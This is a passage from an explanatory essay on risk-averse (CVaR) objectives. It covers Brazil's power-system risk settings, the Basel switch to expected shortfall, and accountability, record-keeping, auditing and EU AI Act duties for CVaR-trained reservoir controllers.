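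Miguel also wants the committee to adjust the pair to current conditions, as a central bank adjusts its interest rate. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the models already account for reservoir levels and the cost of thermal plants, so they schedule less thermal power when water is plentiful even if the pair stays the same. Lowering the pair because the reservoirs are full would count that water twice. A better reason for changing the pair would be evidence that people had become more willing to accept the risk of shortages, or that the models had become more accurate.

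### The decision and the following months

The CMSE was due to decide by 20 May, but its members voted unanimously to wait a month so that the simulations could include the new reserve plants. On 10 June, the CMSE (2026) announced that it would keep (15,40) for 2027, against the wishes of three-quarters of those who had replied. It also kept (25,35) for long-term planning, which still uses the older version of NEWAVE.

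The committee's main reason was that (15,40) came closest to the existing level of risk aversion, which it considered well suited to how the system really operates. As evidence, it cited a large fall in system charges in recent years. It said that prices now reflect the real cost of generation more accurately and that it needs to intervene less often. It also wanted to keep the level stable for long enough to observe the effects of recent changes to the models.

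The argument from stability is sound, because the authorities changed the pair and the model together in both 2023 and 2025, which makes it very hard to learn what either change did. The fall in system charges is weaker evidence. A more cautious model would reduce the charges by design, because more thermal generation then happens without an order from the committee, and good rainfall would reduce them too. The fall shows that the models and the override are better aligned, but not that their shared level of caution is worth its price.

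The critics got part of what they wanted when the CMSE asked for a timetable of improvements, including better convergence, a review of which historical river flows to use, and the development of alternative models. If NEWAVE's calculations do not converge properly, some of the differences between pairs could be numerical error, so improving convergence could matter more than changing λ by five points.

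Recent overrides have been small. CMSE's *Ata da 319ª Reunião (Ordinária)* (2026), the minutes of the June meeting, records about 86,000 megawatt-hours of out-of-merit thermal generation in March and April, plus 65,000 of imports, to protect reservoirs in the South. The total would meet less than two hours of national demand. To comply with a federal audit court ruling, the committee also adopted rules at that meeting on how it explains and publishes such orders.

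The minutes also give a 98% probability of El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that changes rainfall across Brazil, in the second half of the year. Forecasts still put storage at the end of November at a comfortable level compared with the curve, but the CMSE held an extraordinary meeting on 22 July and backed an earlier start for power plants that already had contracts. *El Niño e Oriente Médio fazem governo antecipar térmicas* (Machado da Costa, 2026) reports a decision to have 1.8 GW running in September, so that a fall in hydropower would not force the country to use more expensive plants. The pair for 2027 did not change. Six weeks after defending the caution built into the models, the committee had added more by starting plants early, which suggests that it does not treat a mean-CVaR objective as a complete statement of its attitude to risk.

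### Why bank regulators replaced value at risk

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, sets international standards for how much capital banks must hold. Its rules long used VaR at a confidence level of 99%, a tail share of 1%, to measure the risk of losses on traded assets. In May 2012, in the first consultation paper of its review of these rules, the Committee proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall (CVaR). It said that VaR does not capture tail risk, which is why option B looked safe earlier. Under VaR alone, a bank would need no capital for a position whose only risk was a 0.5% chance of a loss, however large.

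The Committee settled on a confidence level of 97.5%, a tail share of 2.5%, in its second consultation paper in October 2013. It explained that this would capture a broadly similar amount of risk to the old VaR, while giving more stable results that depended less on a few extreme observations. If losses follow a normal distribution, the two measures are almost equal, with the old one 2.33 standard deviations above the average loss and the new one 2.34. With heavier tails, the new measure is stricter. Under a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common model for market losses, it is about 7% higher than the old one.

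So the Committee, like the CMSE, changed its risk measure and chose the new number to keep roughly the old level of caution. This avoided a sudden jump in capital requirements for banks with ordinary portfolios, and directed the increase at banks whose risks VaR missed. But the case for 97.5% therefore depends on the case for 99%, and matching the two does not explain why society should accept that level of risk from its banks. There is also a practical argument that 97.5% gives a more stable estimate, because a year of about 250 trading days has six in the worst 2.5% but only two or three in the worst 1%. Like the preference for large tail shares in training, this argument does not settle how much protection people should have.

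The Committee held three rounds of consultation on the proposals between 2012 and 2015, all open to the public. It also asked banks to calculate how the rules would affect them. Banks, their trade associations and other financial firms sent most of the replies. Depositors and taxpayers, who may have to cover losses that exceed a bank's capital, took little part. Consumer groups did take part in Brazil's consultation, alongside companies that had money at stake.

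The two measures are also used differently. In Brazil, the pair is part of the objective, so changing the pair directly changes which plants run. The Basel rules use expected shortfall to set a capital requirement, and a bank may still make a risky trade if it holds enough capital. The tail share is only one of several settings that determine the requirement. Banks must calculate expected shortfall for a period of severe market stress, allow more time for assets that are hard to sell, and multiply the result by at least 1.5. A regulator could make the rules much stricter or looser through these settings without changing the 97.5%. Banks still use VaR to check their models against actual results, partly because expected shortfall forecasts are harder to check.

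The Committee published the standard in 2016 and kept the 97.5% level when it revised the standard in 2019. After two postponements, it asked countries to apply the rules from January 2023, but each jurisdiction has to adopt them in its own law. Canada, Japan and China had done so by 2024. By the end of 2025, the European Union had postponed its start to January 2027. The United Kingdom planned to start at the same time, but to delay the rules for banks' own models, which include expected shortfall, until 2028. US regulators had proposed their version in 2023, met strong opposition from banks, and still had no final rule. Some of the world's largest banks were still calculating their capital with VaR more than a decade after the Committee had settled on 97.5%.

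## Accountability for decisions made under a chosen attitude to risk

Brazil's authorities publish the settings of their objective, so people who dislike the result know which committee to complain to. But the designer of a reservoir controller may have chosen a tail share quickly and told nobody. If the controller then floods a street, the residents will want to know why it happened, whether someone did wrong, and who will pay, and the answers may involve different people.

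### Explanation, blame and compensation

Douglas and colleagues distinguish accountability, the duty to explain why something happened, from blameworthiness, which makes it fair for others to rebuke a person, and from liability, the duty to compensate. They add that it is fair to hold someone responsible only if that person knew what they were doing and was free to act on their responsibility.

Sometimes a system causes harm while working as designed. Suppose the utility in the earlier spillway example minimised CVaR at a tail share of 5% and so chose option C, with its 1-in-1,000 chance each year of losing 300. The disaster happens and injures 20 people, as the simulator had predicted such a disaster would. Whoever set the tail share has to explain this and should mention option D, which would have limited the loss to 31 and which the designer would have chosen at any tail share below 0.97%.

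A careful person could have preferred C, which has a slightly lower average loss than D, so the disaster alone doesn't make the designer blameworthy. Blame would be fair if the designer had copied the 5% from a technical paper without considering its effects, or had known that the residents preferred D.

When a utility exposes people to a risk for its customers' benefit, it should compensate anyone who is injured, whether or not it is to blame. Its customers can share the cost through their bills. Douglas and colleagues hold that moral liability depends on blame, but that would leave the injured with nothing whenever the choice had been reasonable, which seems wrong in this case.

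In other cases, the loss estimates are wrong. Suppose an inquiry finds that the modellers overlooked a campsite and that C's disaster injures 40 people instead of 20. At 10 units per injury, the loss rises to 500, and C's CVaR at a tail share of 5% is 10, compared with 6.2 for D. The designer would have chosen D with the right estimate, and even two extra injuries would have been enough to change the choice. But at a tail share of 0.5%, the designer would have chosen D despite the error, so the designer and the modellers both have something to explain. The modellers can be blamed if an ordinary survey would have found the campsite. The utility still owes compensation, although it may be able to recover some of the money from whoever supplied the simulator.

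Scoring each injury as 10 instead of 12 also determines whether C or D is chosen, but that score is a judgement about how bad an injury is. The designer is accountable for that judgement because no survey could have corrected it.

An overseer's failure to intervene is harder to assess. In the earlier storm example, the controller holds water after an early storm and risks losing 3.5, when releasing it would lose 2 for certain. Suppose the duty engineer lets it continue and the loss is 3.5. The engineer should explain what they saw and why they waited. But if they had been told to follow the plan, it would be unfair to blame them for the extra 1.5, because the utility's own calculation at the start of the year favoured holding. Blame would be fair if the controller had departed from the plan and the engineer had noticed and had the time and authority to stop it. The utility owes compensation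 in either case, since it decided how much to rely on the engineer.

The law sometimes makes the user pay. Thoma notes, for example, that German law holds drivers liable for damage caused by their parking sensors. This gives the victim an identifiable person to claim from, and insurance can spread the cost. But Thoma sees something unfair in holding users responsible for choices that they did not control and that can be justified only across a whole fleet. A car owner could reasonably pay through insurance while the manufacturer explains the choice of tail share.

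### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. The argument has four premises:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it.
2. A machine that learns follows rules that it acquired through training or use, which nobody wrote and nobody can fully predict.
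3. Its makers and operators therefore lack the necessary knowledge and control over some of its actions.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.

If all four are true, nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm those actions cause. Matthias did not expect society to solve the problem by giving up such machines.

The second premise describes reinforcement learning well. Douglas and colleagues make a similar point about machine learning in general, where developers can control the training data but cannot predict the output.

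The first premise is too strong if it requires people to foresee each action. A contractor who stores explosives beside a school is responsible for an explosion even without knowing in advance when or how it would happen. The designer who chose C could not predict the year of the disaster but knew its probability. If the utility runs 40 such spillways for 25 years and the risks are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one disaster, so the designer can't treat a disaster as an unforeseeable act of the machine.

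Recording the tail share and loss function narrows the accountability gap because the record shows that a person decided how much weight rare disasters would get and what would count as a disaster. An inquiry can also repeat the comparison with other settings to find out whether they would have prevented the harm. With many trained systems, an inquiry has nothing this specific to examine.

The record closes only part of the responsibility gap. Douglas and colleagues describe several kinds of gap, including one where an official cannot explain a system's decision to the people it affects. With a record, the official can explain the objective the controller was given, but probably not why it opened one gate at four in the morning. If the controller has not learned that objective, the designer is responsible for testing the system too little before using it, which is a real failing but a vaguer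 one than choosing the wrong tail share.

Responsibility can also be lost when it is divided among several people. One engineer sets the tail share, another decides how much weight to give injuries, and a manager approves the controller without asking about either choice. Each can argue that their own decision was harmless. A named person therefore has to approve the tail share and the injury weight together.

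Sweeney's account of proxies suggests another way to close part of the gap. For example, Bill sends John to vote for him at a council meeting. John's vote counts as Bill's, and Bill is responsible for it, but not for a fight that John starts there. A utility could likewise declare in advance that it is responsible for everything its controller does with the gates, including actions that nobody predicted. That would settle who must explain any harm and who must pay for it. It would not make anyone blameworthy for a harm that no reasonable care could have prevented, and perhaps nobody should be. Thoma's doubt about shared responsibility also remains, because the designer's record does not show that users accepted the designer's viewpoint.

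### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure over which they had little control. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light showed that a valve had been sent the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed, but it was stuck open. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew had to fly by hand in conditions for which they had little practice.

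A CVaR-trained controller could put its engineer in the same position, especially if the engineer cannot see the controller's remaining budget. The engineer also gets the least practice in the conditions that matter most, because with one-year episodes and a 5% tail share, a tail year comes once in 20 years on average.

Handovers also complicate accountability. In the earlier example, where 2% of them go wrong and lose 100, the engineer would be logged as in charge during each of those failures. After an early storm, the engineer could be criticised both for overriding the controller and for letting it take the risk.

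A record that only names the engineer as overseer would make this worse. The record should also show what information the engineer had, how many minutes they had to act, what they had authority to change and what would probably have happened if they had stopped the system. An engineer who ignored a clear alarm could still be blamed for that, but not for a tail share they had no part in choosing.

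### What a usable record would contain

The record should let an outsider repeat the designer's comparison of policies and get the same result. The table contains invented entries for a utility that chose option D.

| Item | Example entry | Why an inquiry needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Tail share | 0.5% | At 5%, the utility would have chosen C |
| Weight on CVaR (λ) | 0.9 | Limits the extra average loss the utility would accept to nine units per unit of CVaR |
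| Unit of loss | 1 unit = $1 million of repairs; each injury = 10 units | The value of an injury can reverse the choice |
| What scores zero | Complaints, and crop damage outside the valley | Training ignores any harm scored at zero |
| Horizon | One year from 1 October, evaluated once at the start | Affects whether the controller gambles after a loss |
| Pooling | All losses around one reservoir, added together | A total hides who suffers, and separate reservoirs may share a fault |
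| Loss assigned to a shutdown | 0 if the engineer stops the system, 5 if it stops itself | Affects whether the controller asks, acts alone or switches itself off |
| Reasons | Most households preferred D when shown both options | Distinguishes a considered choice from a copied number |
| People consulted | Households below the dam and farms; campsite visitors not reached | Shows whose objections the utility heard |

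The record should also name the person who approved the settings, identify the version of the simulator, and state how close the decision was. A resident can understand "we would have chosen C if the tail share had been above 0.97%" more easily than the tail share alone. The utility should complete the record before the system goes into service, because after a flood it could easily come up with good reasons for the settings it chose.

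A complete record can still describe a bad decision. If a utility company recorded that it had ignored injuries, the record would explain its choice but not justify it.

### Checking a reported CVaR

The record should include the CVaR the designer expects from the finished policy. An auditor can check this figure in the simulator, but 1,000 episodes give only ten observations in the worst 1%.

Option C has a true CVaR of 30 at that tail share. An auditor who simulates 1,000 independent years has a 37% chance of seeing no disaster and estimating zero, a 37% chance of seeing exactly one and estimating correctly, and a 26% chance of seeing more and estimating at least 60. If a designer tested ten policies like C this way and reported only the best result, the reported CVaR would almost certainly be zero. The auditor should therefore run new episodes instead of relying on those the designer used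 to choose the policy.

More simulation reduces this error but does not test whether the simulator is accurate. Real outcomes could test that, but one dam's record is usually too short to include rare disasters. Combining 50-year records from 20 similar dams would give 1,000 years of data, but one regional storm could affect many of the dams at once, so the combined data would contain less information than 1,000 independent years.

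CVaR also has the drawback that no fair scoring rule exists for it, as Tilmann Gneiting (2011) showed in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. Suppose several forecasters estimate a statistic of next year's loss, such as its average, VaR or CVaR, and an auditor scores them once the loss is known. A scoring rule is fair if it gives the best average score to whoever states the statistic's true value. Squared error is fair for the average, and fair rules also exist for VaR.

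Option B from the first example shows why. At a tail share of 10%, B's 5% chance of losing 100 has a CVaR of 50, and so does a certain loss of 50. A fair rule would have to give a forecast of 50 the best average score in both cases. Now suppose a coin toss decides which of the two the utility faces. Each forecast's average score is then halfway between its average scores in the two cases, so 50 must still score best. But the worst 10% of outcomes now consists of 2.5 percentage points with a loss of 100 and 7.5 points with a loss of 50, so the true CVaR is 62.5 and the rule would give the best average score to a wrong forecast.

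The contradiction disappears if forecasters also have to state the VaR, which is 0 for option B and 50 for the certain loss. The two cases then have different correct answers. Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel (2016), in *Higher Order Elicitability and Osband's Principle*, proved that fair rules do exist for VaR and CVaR together. When CVaR is positive, one such rule scores a forecast of VaR v and CVaR c, after a loss L, as

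(v + max(L − v, 0)/α)/c + ln c

where α is the tail share and lower scores are better. The part in brackets comes from the minimisation formula for CVaR, so its average is lowest when v is the true VaR. The whole score is then lowest, on average, when c is also the true CVaR.

A designer should therefore report both figures, so that an auditor can compare the designer's forecasts with someone else's. Gneiting's result still allows simpler checks, such as whether losses beyond the reported VaR are as large on average as the designer predicted. All of these checks need enough bad outcomes, and none can show that the designer chose the right tail share.

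### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act contains detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, but as of December 2026 most of them do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses that includes critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing EU safety laws.

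The delay occurred partly because technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The law presumes that a system meeting these standards complies with the corresponding duties, so a future standard on risk management could influence which risk measures companies use.

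The duties apply to a system already in service when they begin only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amending law doesn't specify whether a new tail share would count as a significant change. If a new tail share did count, a private utility might keep a poor setting to avoid the duties.

The Act would not cover every reservoir controller. The infrastructure category includes safety components used in supplying water, so a controller for a drinking-water dam could qualify, while one that handles only stormwater might not. The amended definition of a safety component covers components intended to prevent or reduce danger and those whose failure would endanger people or property. A system intended only to optimise performance has no safety function, but it could still qualify if its failure would be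 dangerous.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, the "provider", usually the company that develops the system, must identify foreseeable risks and reduce them as far as technically feasible. The remaining risk, both from each hazard and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not define "acceptable" or name a risk measure. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* calls for further guidance on the Act's safeguards.

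The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, without specifying how to combine them. Multiplying the two gives the plain average, so a provider could call option C safer than option D even though C's disaster is far larger. Article 9 requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A limit on CVaR would meet this requirement, but a limit on the probability of a large loss presumably would too, even though it ignores how large the loss is. Still, fixing the measure in advance prevents the provider from later choosing the one that makes the results look best.

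The Act comes closest to requiring a recorded tail share in its rules on technical documentation. The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* requires providers to describe "what the system is designed to optimise for", the relevance of its parameters, the reasons for key design choices and why the performance metrics are appropriate. A provider would struggle to do this properly for a CVaR-trained controller without giving the tail share, the weight and the unit of loss. But the annex does not name these settings, and a provider might write only that the system "reduces losses in adverse years".

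*Technical documentation obligations for AI providers*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the documentation's audience as national authorities and "deployers", the organisations that use a system, which leaves out the public. Deployers also receive instructions for use. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires these to cover accuracy, known risks and oversight measures, but does not specifically require them to cover the objective. None of these provisions requires anyone to disclose a tail share to the people who bear the losses.

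Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, a person significantly affected by certain decisions based on a high-risk system has a right to have the deployer explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article excludes critical infrastructure. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, lists the exclusions as digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Households below a drinking-water dam would therefore have no right to an explanation, even if the controller counted as high-risk. It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027, because the amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but not Article 86.

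The oversight duties could help to protect engineers from unfair blame. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For a controller trained on static CVaR, they would seem to need a display of the remaining budget. During a flood, a reservoir may have no safe state in which to stop, so the provider would have to plan a safe handover instead.

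The EU AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says overseers should have "the necessary competence, training and authority". This would give an engineer grounds to object to a purely nominal oversight role, but no say over the tail share. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, includes a warning that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

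### A voluntary standard for comparison

IEEE Standard 7000, a 2021 standard from an international association of engineers, focuses more on how designers decide what matters. Designers who follow it identify the people a system will affect, find out what those people value, and trace those values through to the system's requirements. Douglas and colleagues quote its definition of ethical risk as a risk "to ethical values", which is broader than the probability and severity of harm.

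A utility that followed the standard would have much of the material for the last two entries in the table, the reasons and the people consulted. It would also have to explain how residents' concerns affected the measure of loss. But the standard is voluntary, and it sets out a process instead of a limit on risk. It does not specify a tail share or require CVaR, so the residents would have to ask for those details during the consultation.
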